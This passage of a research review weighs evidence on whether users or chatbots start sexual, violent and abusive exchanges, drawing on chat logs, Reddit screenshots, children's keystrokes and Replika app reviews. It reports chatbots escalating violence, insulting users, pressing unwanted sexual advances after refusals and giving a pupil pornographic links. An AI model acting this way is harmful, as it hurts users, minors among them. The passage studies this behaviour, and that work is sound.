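Li and colleagues used the greetings that appear before the user types anything to sort the chatbots into types. But they do not state whether the greeting was part of the chatbot's record when they labelled the sessions.

If the researchers counted the creator's greeting as part of the chatbot's side, one explicit greeting would mark that side as sexual in every session with that chatbot, whatever the model wrote afterwards. Some of the 70 sessions might then contain no sexual text from the model. If they left the greeting out, the sexual text must have come from the model's replies, but a user's mild first message might have been a reply to an explicit greeting. In both cases the creator could have started the sexual exchange, and none of the four patterns accounts for that.

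### What creators contribute

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) examines 2.1 million English greetings collected between July 2024 and January 2025.

Three of the ten most used characters in the data open with an insult. One calls the user a fool, another a chump, and a character named Alice the Bully begins, "Get out of my way, you dweeb." The site listed 259 million interactions for Alice alone. An insult classifier that treated this greeting as chatbot output could flag every one of Alice's sessions, even those where the user and the model were polite afterward.

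In Lee and Joseph's data, 1.6% of the characters accounted for more than 80% of all interactions, so a few creators can influence a very large number of conversations.

Creators often also decide how the character and the user will relate to each other. Kieserman and colleagues found that 63% of the most popular Character.AI chatbots, and 51% of a random sample, came with text that set up an intimate relationship with the user. Among the popular chatbots, 26% had a built-in imbalance of power, typically with the character as the user's boss, captor or social superior, and an overlapping 18% featured jealous or obsessive attachment. When creators wrote violence into the relationship, the character was more often the violent one than the user. A chatbot that is possessive or threatens the user may therefore be following its description closely.

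A persona can also invite hostility from the user. One FlowGPT chatbot asks users to play a bully, and others present themselves as slaves or victims of sexual violence. Li and colleagues report that users were particularly likely to write degrading language to the slave and victim characters. Among the four patterns, such a session may count as "only the user" or "both", even though the chatbot's creator wrote the user's role. Users still chose to play that role, but their insults are weak evidence of how they would treat a chatbot that had not invited insults.

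Li and colleagues suggest that NSFW chatbots may give people a safe outlet for aggressive thoughts. The sessions do not show whether users arrived with such thoughts or were following the scene they were given.

Creators do not fully control the result. In the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues read, some Character.AI creators had to work out by trial and error how their text affected the character, and others saw their role-plays go off course despite a lot of effort. Some creators deliberately left the scene to the user, as in one popular description that told users to make up the situation and role-play however they wanted.

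A broader test also suggests that the character matters. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) put 5,000 questions from 16 safety categories to chatbots on 16 character platforms. On average, 65.1% of the replies were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for the baselines. That gap could come from the platforms' choice of language models as well as from the personas. More relevantly, safety varied a great deal between characters and was strongly correlated with their features. The correlation doesn't establish that those features caused the differences, and the test measured how characters answer questions, not what they do unprompted.

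Li and colleagues ask whether FlowGPT's chatbot creators, its users or both should be responsible for moderating the content they produce together. The question leaves out FlowGPT itself, which hosts the chatbots, and the companies whose models generate the replies, although elsewhere the researchers call on platforms to moderate manipulative features. Of all these parties, only FlowGPT could easily show researchers the creators' hidden instructions.

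Outsiders can already see more of what creators write on Character.AI. Of the characters Lee and Joseph collected, 33% had a long description and only 4% had a full definition. If those figures are typical, the greeting is most of what many creators write. A researcher who saved the greeting separately from the replies could often tell whether the creator or the model made the first threat or sexual remark.

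## Who starts it: conversations read turn by turn

Researchers need the messages in their original order to find out who made the first threat or sexual remark. They have traced that order in public conversations from 2023 with general-purpose chatbots, and in screenshots of companion chatbots that users posted on Reddit. The two sources suggest different answers, partly because "starting" can mean several things.

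### Starting, following and escalating

A party starts a harmful exchange if it is the first to introduce or ask for a kind of content. It follows if it responds with the same kind of content, and escalates if it goes further than the other party did. One party can do more than one of these within a few turns.

In a conversation that Zhang and colleagues describe, a user joked about dunking their head in a barrel of nuclear waste. Replika replied with a pun, which the user praised. It then described a growing nuclear explosion and asked for the launch codes so that it could bomb something. The user started the dark joke, and Replika escalated it. Zhang and colleagues class Replika as an enabler here. Their four roles are based on who began and how directly Replika took part, not on who escalated the exchange.

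A message can also start a harmful exchange without containing any harmful words. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, give the example of a user who asked a chatbot to play a character, then described an arrogant 20-year-old who enjoys bullying. OpenAI's moderation classifier scored the description at 0.1 and the chatbot's reply at 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user had asked for a bully, but the scores alone make it look as if the chatbot started the exchange.

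### Reading backwards from the worst message

Schneider and colleagues wanted to know whether people provoke chatbots into toxic replies or chatbots produce them spontaneously. They took the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which come from a free website for trying out and comparing chatbots, and removed those whose opening messages looked copied or automated, leaving about 295,000. They then drew 500 at random from the conversations with at least one message scoring 0.25 or higher. In each, they found the highest-scoring message, read what came before it and decided what had triggered it.

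They ended up with five triggers. The example for "demanded" below is invented, and the others paraphrase theirs.

| Trigger | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded | Only a toxic reply would follow the instruction | A user asks for ten cruel insults |
| Provoked | The other party invites a toxic reply, but a milder one would also do | A user asks the chatbot to play a pirate who has permission to insult them |
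| Hinted | The earlier messages suggest toxicity but don't lead one to expect it | A user wants funnier names for a company filming a 1942 naval battle, and one suggestion is about sinking the Japanese |
| Emotional reaction | One party is upset by what the other wrote | A chatbot says it can't know how Spotify structures a file, and the user swears at it |
| Voluntary | Nothing earlier in the conversation points to it | A user opens with an explicit request |

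Users were the main source of toxicity. Only users demanded or provoked toxic text, and only users reacted emotionally, usually after a refusal or a poor answer. Chatbots also tended to write toxic text when the user had only hinted at it. They very rarely did so without any hint, and Schneider and colleagues attribute those cases to errors in reasoning about confusing prompts. For instance, one user asked for a non-erotic dialogue containing an anatomical word and received an erotic one.

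The distinction between "demanded" and "voluntary" is less meaningful than it looks, because both labels attribute the text to the user and the choice between them depends on which of two messages a classifier scored higher. On this website the user always writes first, so a toxic opening message is voluntary by definition. If the chatbot's reply scores higher than the opening, the same conversation counts as demanded instead.

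The same problem affects a second piece of evidence in the study. Large jumps in score from one message to the next were much more common in user messages. But Schneider and colleagues set the score before the first message to zero, so an explicit opening always counts as a jump by the user, while an equally explicit reply does not count as one.

They disagreed with the classifier in 8% of the 500 conversations. The classifier was wrong in 4.6%, as when a programmer asked how to remove "these children", meaning parts of a web page. Another 3.4% contained text that is toxic only in some contexts, such as a user's claim that Japan discriminates severely against women.

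The classifier also scored some messages too low. It gave 0.36 to a question about an adult film actress and 0 to a request for a sexual story involving a 13-year-old. A conversation containing a message like the second could enter the sample only if another message in it scored high. The 8% therefore measures false alarms, not how many toxic conversations the classifier missed.

### Cause and responsibility

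Schneider and colleagues conclude that language models probably don't need strict regulation, as long as people don't deliberately misuse them. That condition fits poorly with their main finding that people actively seek out toxic content.

The finding is fairly convincing for this website. Removing copied openings probably took out many jailbreak templates, and keeping them would have raised the users' share further. The researchers also read the conversations, so they recognized polite requests for something vile that a classifier would have missed.

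The finding is harder to extend to other chatbots because most of the models were small assistants from 2023, with around 13 billion parameters. The sessions also had no greeting written by the chatbot's creator, which could have started a scene before the user arrived. Zhang and colleagues found Replika telling users that they were worthless, sometimes without apparent provocation, whereas Schneider and colleagues saw chatbots react with negative emotion only when users had instructed them to.

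Sampling by score probably also favours the conclusion. Explicit words get high scores, and people who want them often ask for them. Messages in which a chatbot gently encourages a dangerous plan may never reach 0.25. The share started by users could be lower among all harmful conversations, including the softly worded ones.

Newer logs offer only limited support. In *ShareChat*, whose shared conversations run to October 2025, user messages have a higher average toxicity score on the Detoxify classifier than chatbot messages (0.025 against 0.017), but these averages don't show who went first. How the two sides compare also depends on the classifier, and *ShareChat* suggests that Detoxify and OpenAI's tool are calibrated to different styles of writing.

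Showing that users caused every toxic reply would not be enough to argue against regulation, because the person who causes a text may not be the one who should prevent it. Someone who asks for instructions to hurt a neighbour is to blame for asking, but the neighbour's safety depends on whether the model answers, and the company controls that. In the same collection of conversations, users started most of the toxic exchanges with both Llama-2-13B-chat and Vicuna-33B, if Schneider and colleagues are right. Yet Llama-2-13B-chat produced flagged text far less often than its users wrote it, while Vicuna-33B produced it nearly as often as its users did.

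Their more modest suggestion, that filters could be more lenient when a user has asked for the content, is reasonable for some requests. Erotica written for an adult who wants it has no obvious victim, so the user's request is enough to allow it. They also report that a recent OpenAI model refused to chat with a user who said they were lonely, depressed and wanted to hurt themselves, and such a refusal could itself do harm. But a user's request is not enough to allow hateful content, and they came across many requests for it that they thought a chatbot should refuse.

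### Which models receive hostile messages

Some models receive more hostility than others, as one would expect if chatbots provoked it. Zeng and colleagues compared 24 models in LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with at least 2,000 English conversations. The share of conversations in which OpenAI's classifier flagged a user message for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5-3B, a small open model.

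Models with more safety training generally had lower rates, though not always. Vicuna-7B had one of the lowest (0.77%), and ChatGLM-6B, which its developers had tuned for chat, had one of the highest (4.28%).

To see whether the models' replies were responsible, Zeng and colleagues separated the user's first message, which no reply could have provoked, from those that followed a reply.

| User messages | Lowest model | Highest model | Highest ÷ lowest | Coefficient of variation |
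|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 0.20% | 7.03% | 35.8 | 1.14 |
| Messages after a reply | 0.34% | 2.26% | 6.7 | 0.44 |

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how spread out the models are relative to their average. It is a better guide here than the ratio of 35.8, which depends on only six flagged first messages to one model. Removing repeated opening messages cuts that ratio to 15.4 and the coefficient to 0.88, which is still twice the coefficient for later messages.

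Most of the difference between models was therefore already present in users' first messages. Zeng and colleagues conclude that different models attract different users, and that a model that receives a lot of abuse is not necessarily provoking it.

Most of the text that the classifier flagged as harassment or hate was not aimed at the chatbot, such as requests for racist jokes, so "abuse" is a loose term for it. The comparison between models therefore mainly reflects which models people used to request such text.

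A model's behavior may also influence who chooses to use it, and so encourage hostile first messages without provoking any within a conversation. Someone who learns that a model will write racist jokes has a reason to come back and open the next session with a flagged message. The collection has no user identifiers, so nobody can tell these returning users from newcomers.

Visitors to the website could either choose a model or compare two without knowing which they were, and the release does not mark which conversations were anonymous comparisons. Users in those comparisons could not pick a model for its reputation, so their conversations would be a useful test of the explanation if researchers could identify them.

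### When in a conversation it happens

Zeng and colleagues also tracked the flags from their phrase list over the first twelve user turns and grouped the patterns by what the user was doing.

| Phrase-list flags | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the model, including jailbreaks and demands | 1.14% | 0.53% | 0.74% |
| Profanity, insults, threats and identity hate | 0.84% | 0.77% | 1.25% |

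(The 0.77% follows from the 63% rise that they report between turns 2 and 12.)

Pressure on the model peaks in the opening message, which makes sense because many people who try to override a chatbot's rules start with a prepared text. Insults and threats increase later in the session, which Zeng and colleagues interpret as growing frustration.

Zeng and colleagues followed only the conversations that lasted at least twelve user turns. In that fixed group, the rate rose from 0.53% at turn 2 to 1.25% at turn 12. The rise is therefore not due only to people who swear a lot having longer conversations, which would make them a growing share of those still talking at turn 12 even if nobody became more hostile.

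It is less certain whether the rise reflects frustration. Nearly nine in ten of the flags in the second row are for profanity. Most profanity flags are false alarms, and the rates by turn do not correct for this. Role-play that becomes cruder as it goes on would produce the same rise even if no one were annoyed.

Other evidence partly fits the frustration account. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined how people respond to chatbots' answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Later user messages often contained negative feedback but rarely praise. The feedback was concentrated in later turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M but spread more evenly in WildChat, so the pattern may depend on the website or the model.

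The same study ran the Perspective classifier on three groups of user messages: those that led to positive feedback, those that led to negative feedback, and a random selection. In both collections, toxicity was slightly higher in the messages that led to positive feedback. Presumably some of these users had asked for something toxic and liked what they got, so toxic language from a user doesn't reliably indicate that the conversation is going badly.

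### Apologies and what comes after them

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, hostile user messages were more common after a chatbot apologized than after its other replies. Zeng and colleagues examined 721,020 chatbot replies and the user message that followed each one. Their phrase list flagged 3.16% of the messages after an apology and 1.66% of those after any other reply.

OpenAI's classifier showed the same pattern, flagging harassment or hate in 1.73% of messages after an apology and 0.64% after other replies. This agreement is useful because the two detectors make different mistakes.

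The link between apologies and hostile messages could have several uninteresting explanations, and Zeng and colleagues checked some of them. They measured the link with odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a hostile message are twice as high after an apology.

| Comparison, using the phrase list | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.94 |
| Adjusted for refusals, hedging, length of reply and position in the conversation | 1.56 |
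| Also adjusted for whether the user's previous message was hostile | 1.25 |
| Leaving out replies that refused a request | 1.62 |
| Leaving out conversations with any jailbreak flag | 1.52 |

The third row is the most informative. Users who have just been hostile are very likely to be hostile again, and chatbots often apologise to them. Accounting for this earlier hostility removes about half of the remaining link when the phrase list is the detector, but less with OpenAI's classifier, where the odds ratio falls from 2.19 to 1.64. Some of the link remains with both detectors, and the odds ratio was above 1 in 20 of the 23 models that had enough data.

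#### Why more apologetic models met less hostility

Across models, the relationship runs the other way. Models that apologised more often received fewer harassment flags after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47 over 24 models. This sounds like a contradiction, but both patterns can hold at once. Suppose two invented models each write 10,000 replies:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with an apology | 2,000 | 1,000 |
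| Hostile messages after an apology | 40 (2%) | 60 (6%) |
| Hostile messages after other replies | 80 (1%) | 270 (3%) |
| **All hostile messages** | **120 (1.2%)** | **330 (3.3%)** |

With either model, a hostile message is twice as likely after an apology. But Model A apologises twice as often as Model B and still receives far less hostility, because its users are calmer or its answers are better. These numbers give no reason to think that making Model B apologise more would reduce hostility, although someone who saw only the totals might think so.

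The real models may differ in the same way. Models trained to be polite and careful apologise often, and they may also attract calmer users and annoy them less. Because there are only 24 models and they differ in so many ways, the correlation cannot isolate the effect of apologies.

The link within conversations does not prove that apologies cause hostility either. A chatbot usually apologises because it has made a mistake or won't do what the user wants, and either could anger the user however the reply was worded. When Zeng and colleagues checked a small sample of genuine apologies, 56.6% came with a refusal or no real answer. They suggest that models may have learned to apologise instead of fixing the problem, and that developers should treat an apology that avoids the question as a cue to improve the answer.

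That advice is sensible, but the data cannot show whether the apology or the failure itself annoyed users. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that establishing the cause would take an experiment. One could take a set of failed answers and randomly add an apology to half of them.

### Screenshots from companion forums

The conversations so far involve chatbots built mainly to answer questions. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied companion chatbots, using more than 30,000 dialogues from screenshots that people posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. About 57% of the screenshots came from the main Character.AI forum, 30% from the main Replika forum, and 9% from forums whose names advertise adult or unfiltered chat.

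Zhang and colleagues used the same Replika forum up to March 2023, so some screenshots may appear in both studies. Findings the two studies share are therefore not fully independent evidence.

The median dialogue has five turns. Chu and colleagues used an AI model to identify who wrote each message in the screenshots. Three people checked its labels and found that about 89% were correct. That is good enough for describing topics, but mislabeled speakers are a serious source of error in deciding who went first.

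#### Who crossed the line first

OpenAI's moderation classifier gave a score above 0.5 to at least one message in 26.8% of the dialogues. Chu and colleagues call the first such message in a dialogue a "first spike" and report who wrote it. According to the paper's text, users "overwhelmingly initiate harmful dialogue" and lead in every category. Its own counts support this only for the first turn and for self-harm:

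| Content | User, turn 1 | Chatbot, turn 1 | User, turns 1–4 | Chatbot, turns 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 674 | 383 | 1,268 | 1,262 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 1,476 | 1,909 |
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,947 | 2,339 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 164 | 70 |

Over the first four turns, users and chatbots produced the same number of spikes in sexual content, and chatbots produced more in violence and harassment. But chatbots wrote about 55% of all the messages, so they had more chances to spike. After adjusting for that, users and chatbots spike about equally often in harassment, and users spike more often in sexual content. The counts do not show that users overwhelmingly start any of the three.

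They cannot show that chatbots do, either. Turn 1 is the first message in the screenshot, which may be the fiftieth in the conversation. A user who spends an hour steering a character towards a fight and posts only the last five messages could look innocent. As with the bully, a spike in a chatbot's message may be exactly what the user asked for in mild words.

#### Whether chatbots followed or escalated

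Chu and colleagues next looked at how chatbots replied to user messages that scored above 0.5. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, sorted the replies into five types, from playing along to refusing politely. The chatbots played along with 60% to 70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones. They refused or deflected less than 10% of the time, except with self-harm, where about 12% of replies were polite refusals and 27% were incoherent or did not answer.

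These shares are rough. When two people labelled 100 of the replies, GPT-4.1 chose the correct type for 61.3%. Some replies are also hard to classify. In one role-play, a user said they had killed the character's whole family, and the chatbot called the user a monster. The reply condemns the killing but continues the scene, so it could count as chastising the user or as playing along.

Chu and colleagues say that companion chatbots often amplify what users bring to them, but their measurements mostly show chatbots following the user's lead. They found that replies to a spike scored higher than chatbot messages usually do. A reply can score higher than usual and still be much milder than the user's message. Their regression suggests that many were, because a user message scoring 1 instead of 0 went with a reply that scored about 0.21 higher for sexual content, 0.17 for violence and 0.12 for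 harassment. To show escalation, they would have to compare each reply with the message it answered and count how often the chatbot went further.

They also looked mainly at how chatbots respond to users' messages. They acknowledge that users may adapt to chatbots too, and that longer conversations might show more of this.

#### What posters choose to share

People choose which chats to post. Chu and colleagues found that humour was the most common theme in Reddit users' replies to posts with high-scoring chatbot messages, making up about a quarter of the topics. If people find outrageous exchanges funny, users have more reason to post them than to post dull refusals.

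Users' choices about which exchanges to post can change the results a great deal. Suppose users send 1,000 violent messages, and the chatbot plays along with 300 and refuses 700. If users post 10% of the exchanges where it plays along and 2% of the refusals, Reddit will receive 30 exchanges where it plays along and 14 refusals. A researcher studying those posts would find that the chatbot played along 68% of the time, when the true rate was 30%. The bias could also run the other way, since people post refusals to complain about filters.

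This problem affects the 26.8% figure for dialogues with a high-scoring message even more, because that figure depends directly on how eager people are to share such dialogues. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection overrepresents extreme exchanges and that their results describe shared logs, not companion chatbots in general.

Selection may hide cases of sexual content as well as add them. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of what people write about in companion forums on Reddit, found that sexual or erotic role-play was the main subject of less than 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots. Companionship and romance were each about six times as common. The study notes that some forums ban explicit material and that users may keep it to themselves. The figure also leaves out posts that only mention sexual role-play, so it does not mean that such role-play is rare in the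 conversations.

Researchers can avoid relying on the conversations users choose to post by talking to the chatbots themselves. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* sent simulated users to Character.AI and avoided characters with toxic personalities, such as bullies. It judged 35.7% of the replies in 1,586 exchanges harmful. Neither selective posting nor cruel personas can explain that figure. But the simulated users expressed hostility, harmful beliefs and plans to take risks, so the rate depends on how often the researchers had them do so.

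## What young people type and what users complain about

Posted screenshots show only the exchanges that users chose to share. A keyboard that records everything a child types avoids this selection bias but doesn't capture the chatbot's replies. App reviews and complaints mostly describe what the chatbot did and leave out what the user typed.

### What a monitoring app recorded

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 3,363 young people in the United States typed into chatbot apps between January and September 2025. Their parents had installed Aura, a paid app for monitoring a child's phone or tablet, and the children used its optional keyboard, which records keystrokes. The study covers 88 apps whose main purpose is talking to an AI. It leaves out the chatbots inside Snapchat and Meta's apps, anything typed in a browser, and spoken conversations.

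The researchers counted in user-app-days. One user-app-day is everything that one user typed into one app on one day, so a child who used two apps on Monday adds two. A language model read the text of all 42,355 user-app-days and assigned each one to any of 11 themes that applied. These are the themes most relevant here, along with the most common one:

| Theme | Share of user-app-days | Share of users | Average days per user with the theme |
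|---|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot as a tool | 62.2% | 83.1% | 9.4 |
| Violence | 15.3% | 20.9% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 15.1% | 16.2% | 11.8 |
| General role-play | 8.8% | 18.5% | 6.0 |
| Romantic role-play | 8.4% | 14.8% | 7.1 |
| Requests for sexual information or images | 3.2% | 15.7% | 2.6 |

(The last column follows from the published counts.)

Almost as many users asked for sexual information or images (527) as took part in sexual role-play (544), but the role-play took up more than four times as many days. The requests include both questions about what a condom is and requests for nude pictures.

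The researchers checked the language model by comparing its labels with human labels for 360 records. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each theme with all themes weighted equally, was 0.807. That is good for this kind of labelling, though an average can hide a weaker score for violence or sexual role-play. The two human coders had an average kappa of 0.704 on the 40 records they both labelled. If those 40 were typical, only about six of them involved violence.

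#### What the 15% means

A few heavy users strongly influence the shares of days. The median user had four user-app-days and the most active had 364. The half of users with four or fewer account for at most 16% of all the days. The share of users is therefore a better guide to how many young people typed violent text (21%) or sexual text (16%). These are percentages of young people who used chatbot apps, not of all young people.

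The study labels a child's whole day of chats as violent if it contains one violent message. The label covers punches and slaps in a role-play as well as killings, so a day with a single fictional punch gets the same label as a day with hours of described torture. The study has no separate label for threats against real people. It also has no label for insults, so it can't show how often young people insult chatbots.

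Days with violence also had the highest word counts, followed by days with sexual role-play. Maheux and colleagues suggest that violent exchanges may involve or elicit more engagement. Part of this link probably exists because longer conversations have more chances to include violence.

#### Differences by age and by app

Younger users had larger shares of violent and sexual days:

| Share of user-app-days | Under 12 | 16 and 17 |
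|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot as a tool | 47–53% | 80% |
| Violence | 15–24% | 6–8% |
| Sexual role-play | 11–19% | 2–8% |
| Romantic role-play | 6–14% | 2–8% |

The figures are ranges because the study reports each year of age separately, but groups together everyone aged nine or under. For the older teenagers, it gives a single range for the two kinds of role-play.

Part of the gap comes from older teenagers using chatbots on more days, often for schoolwork. Ten extra days of homework help lower a 16-year-old's share of violent days, even if what they type on other days stays the same. Counting violent days per user avoids this problem. The published figures work out to between 1.5 and 2.4 violent days per user under 12, and about one per user aged 16 or 17. The gap is smaller on this measure, but the younger users still have more violent days.

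The figures for the youngest users are also uncertain. Only 429 users were under 12, and the ten-year-olds contributed just 1,196 user-app-days. One ten-year-old who acted out fights on 120 days would add ten percentage points to that group's violence rate. Some of the ages are wrong. Parents entered the birth years, and eight users were listed as one year old. An older brother or a parent may have been using the device.

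Maheux and colleagues point out another problem with comparing ages. Parents may be more likely to monitor a young child who already takes risks, while older teenagers may be better at avoiding monitoring, for example by using a friend's phone. Both would make younger users look worse than older ones.

Young people mostly used general-purpose chatbots as tools, and ChatGPT accounted for 77% of the days with tool use as a theme. Sexual, romantic and violent role-play was common on companion and role-play apps such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and CHAI. But ChatGPT had so many users that it appeared under every theme, and more than 100 of them used it for romantic role-play.

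Maheux and colleagues think their figures probably understate the problem, because monitored children have more supervision than most and can switch the keyboard off before an explicit conversation. That may be right, but worried parents are also more likely to buy a monitoring app, which would push the figures up. Six of the nine authors work for Aura, which sells its product to worried parents, and two of the six own shares in the company. It would be useful for researchers without that interest to repeat the study.

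#### Whether the chatbots invited the violence

Maheux and colleagues suggest that young people may have typed violent text because chatbots started or escalated violent conversations. They acknowledge elsewhere that they could not study the chatbots' replies, which the keystroke data do not include.

The suggestion is plausible for some apps. Of the Character.AI descriptions that Kieserman and colleagues examined, 10% set up a high-stakes situation, usually with the user in danger or trapped with the character. In some, the user had been kidnapped or captured. A child who types "I punch him and run" may be responding sensibly to such an opening, but a child attacking a friendly character for fun could type the same words, and a record of the typing alone would not distinguish the two.

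The evidence Maheux and colleagues cite is about Replika and includes Zhang and colleagues' study of Reddit posts. That study collected harmful exchanges, so it could show that Replika was sometimes abusive. The cited evidence does not show that Replika or any other chatbot caused the violent messages in the Aura data.

Checking when violence first appears in the keystrokes could narrow the possibilities a little. If it often appeared in a child's first message to an app with no opening scene, the chatbot could not have provoked it within that conversation. If it appeared only later, the chatbot might have introduced it, or the child's own story might have reached a fight. Researchers would need the chatbot's replies to tell which.

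### What pupils typed into a school chatbot

For *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025), from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, read two sets of anonymous logs from chatbots used for teaching. The logs include both the users' prompts and the chatbots' replies. One set contains 282 prompts from a single science class, and the other contains 26,525 prompts from a chatbot that several teachers used.

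Pupils typed many sexual prompts, from asking what sex is to making explicit requests. Some asked about stabbing other students or building a bomb, and often also asked how to make the act legal. Others swore at the chatbot or typed racist slurs to see what it would do. The chatbot refused some prompts, but it complied with at least two requests for sexual writing and gave one pupil a list of pornographic websites.

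These chatbots were there to help with lessons, so it is fairly clear that the pupils brought up the sex and violence. We can't tell how common this was among pupils, because Khoo and colleagues did not publish rates and the logs have no student identifiers, so one pupil could have written dozens of the prompts.

Two teachers whom the researchers interviewed offered explanations. One thought pupils felt safe asking a chatbot things they would never ask an adult, and noticed far more inappropriate questions when pupils worked alone than in groups. The other said pranksters soon got bored. If they are right, the same pupils might type very different things at home, where nobody is watching and the chatbot may respond in kind.

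Children's intentions are also easy to misread. Khoo and colleagues found that children often ask what a rude or sexual word means, and a classifier could mistake such a question for abuse. One pupil used a swear word to compliment the chatbot, which thanked them, but a profanity filter would flag that message.

### Sexual advances in Replika reviews

Complaints supply some of what keystrokes lack. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, looked for reports of unwanted sexual behaviour by Replika in reviews on the Google Play Store. They started with 154,315 English reviews from September 2017 to October 2023 and narrowed them down in stages:

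| Step | Reviews left |
|---|---|
| All English reviews collected | 154,315 |
| After removing very short and longer reviews | 102,585 |
| Negative in tone, according to a classifier | 35,105 |
| Flagged by GPT-3.5 as complaints of sexual harassment | 1,040 |
| Confirmed by people | 800 |

Namvarpour and colleagues then coded the 800 complaints by what had happened. A review could have more than one code.

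| Complaint | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that continued despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual approaches that led to a request for payment | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety settings or commands that did not work | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Uncomfortable role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
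| Not enough detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

The 22.1% is a share of the reviews that the researchers had already selected for complaining of sexual harassment, not of all reviews or of Replika's users. The 177 reviews that complained about persistent advances are about 0.1% of all those collected.

The count of 800 is also incomplete. GPT-3.5 was right about 77% of the reviews it flagged, but the researchers did not read the roughly 34,000 negative reviews it left unflagged, apart from those in a test sample of 500. If that sample was typical, it contained only about 11 genuine complaints, too few to estimate how many the model missed.

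To save money, the researchers dropped reviews of more than 68 tokens, or about 50 words, which removed some of the best evidence. People who explained how a conversation had turned sexual, including what they had said first, would often have needed more words than that. This may be one reason so many of the remaining complaints were too vague to classify.

#### What the reviews suggest about who started it

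Reviewers gave only their own side, and some may have left out flirtatious messages they had sent. Even so, several kinds of complaint are hard to explain by what users typed. Some people had set Replika to act as a friend, mentor or brother and still received advances. Others said they had refused repeatedly, used the command that was supposed to stop a conversation, or downvoted the replies. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors.

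In the most telling complaints, users described receiving a blurred sexual picture they had not asked for, followed by an offer to subscribe. One said this happened at the seventh message of their first conversation. Somebody at the company had to build the feature that attaches a blurred picture to a subscription offer, whereas a language model may start flirting without anyone having planned it. Many reviewers separately described the same sequence, which makes it less likely that their own messages caused it.

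Complaints about Replika surged around September 2022, when its characters became able to send selfies, according to Namvarpour and colleagues. The share of reviews complaining of harassment peaked at 2.97% in what appears to have been December 2022, when the company extended erotic selfies to male characters. (One passage in the paper gives the date as December 2023, but the reviews end before then.) Complaints fell after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023.

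This pattern suggests that the company's decisions strongly affected how often users felt harassed. It is less certain how much of the fall was due to better behaviour by the chatbot. Many paying users wanted the sexual features, and if they posted angry reviews about losing them, harassment complaints would have become a smaller share of all reviews even if their number had stayed the same.

Other users may also have played a part. One reviewer thought people had corrupted the chatbot by talking to it, and some Character.AI users on Reddit had similar theories. This idea has some basis in Replika's case. In a Reddit post that Namvarpour and colleagues cite, the company's chief executive said that by August 2021 it was using its own version of an older OpenAI model, adjusted with user feedback. If people who enjoyed sexual replies rated them highly, they could have made such replies more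 likely for everyone, including people who had only wanted a friend, though the study does not test this.

### Why reviews have no denominator

Reviews show how many reviewers were annoyed enough by Replika's unwanted advances to complain about them. They can't be used to calculate how often Replika made such advances, because they don't include how many people used it or how many of those users received them.

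Suppose two apps each have 10,000 users:

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who receive unwanted advances | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Of those, share who write a complaint | 20% | 2% |
| **Complaints** | **20** | **20** |
| Reviews from everyone else | 495 | 495 |
| **Share of reviews that complain** | **3.9%** | **3.9%** |

The reviews of the two apps look the same, although advances are ten times as common on App B. Its users may be more used to them, more embarrassed, or more likely to delete the app without saying anything.

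Helpline reports have the same limitation. Netsafe's *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) shows that reports to New Zealand's online safety helpline mentioning generative AI rose from about 3 in every 1,000 in 2024 to about 14 in every 1,000 in the first half of 2026. Netsafe warns that some of the increase may reflect growing awareness and that many people never realise or record that AI was involved. Few people report companion chatbots to Netsafe (only about 1% of the AI-related reports), but this doesn't mean the chatbots rarely cause harm.

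Complaints are still useful evidence that something happens at all. One credible account of a chatbot continuing after a clear refusal shows that a safeguard can fail, and 177 accounts make it unlikely that the failure was a one-off.

### Complaints about too little sexual content

On Character.AI, the opposite complaint was far more common in the 2,078 Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues read. Users said the site's filters blocked mild scenes, such as kissing or cuddling, or cut replies off halfway. Some exchanged advice on getting around the filters.

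Users who complained of too much romantic or sexual content were often bothered by its pace or setting. One wanted a character to fall in love with them eventually, but it proposed marriage after a single compliment. Another was distressed enough by a character's coercive behaviour to post a screenshot with a warning about sexual assault.

"Far more common" is only a rough description because Kieserman and colleagues give no counts for the two complaints. They wanted to capture the range of users' experiences and did not measure how consistently they had coded the posts. About 40% of the posts were included because they came from a forum about feeling addicted to chatbots or mentioned addiction, so the collection is not a typical sample of what Character.AI users discuss. People who want explicit scenes may also be more likely to join such forums than people who left after one annoying flirtatious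 reply.

The two studies looked for different complaints, so they don't show that Replika was too sexual for its users and Character.AI not sexual enough. Namvarpour and colleagues searched only for complaints of harassment, so their 800 reviews would not have included one demanding the return of erotic role-play. Kieserman and colleagues looked for problems of any kind and could find complaints of both too much and too little sexual content.

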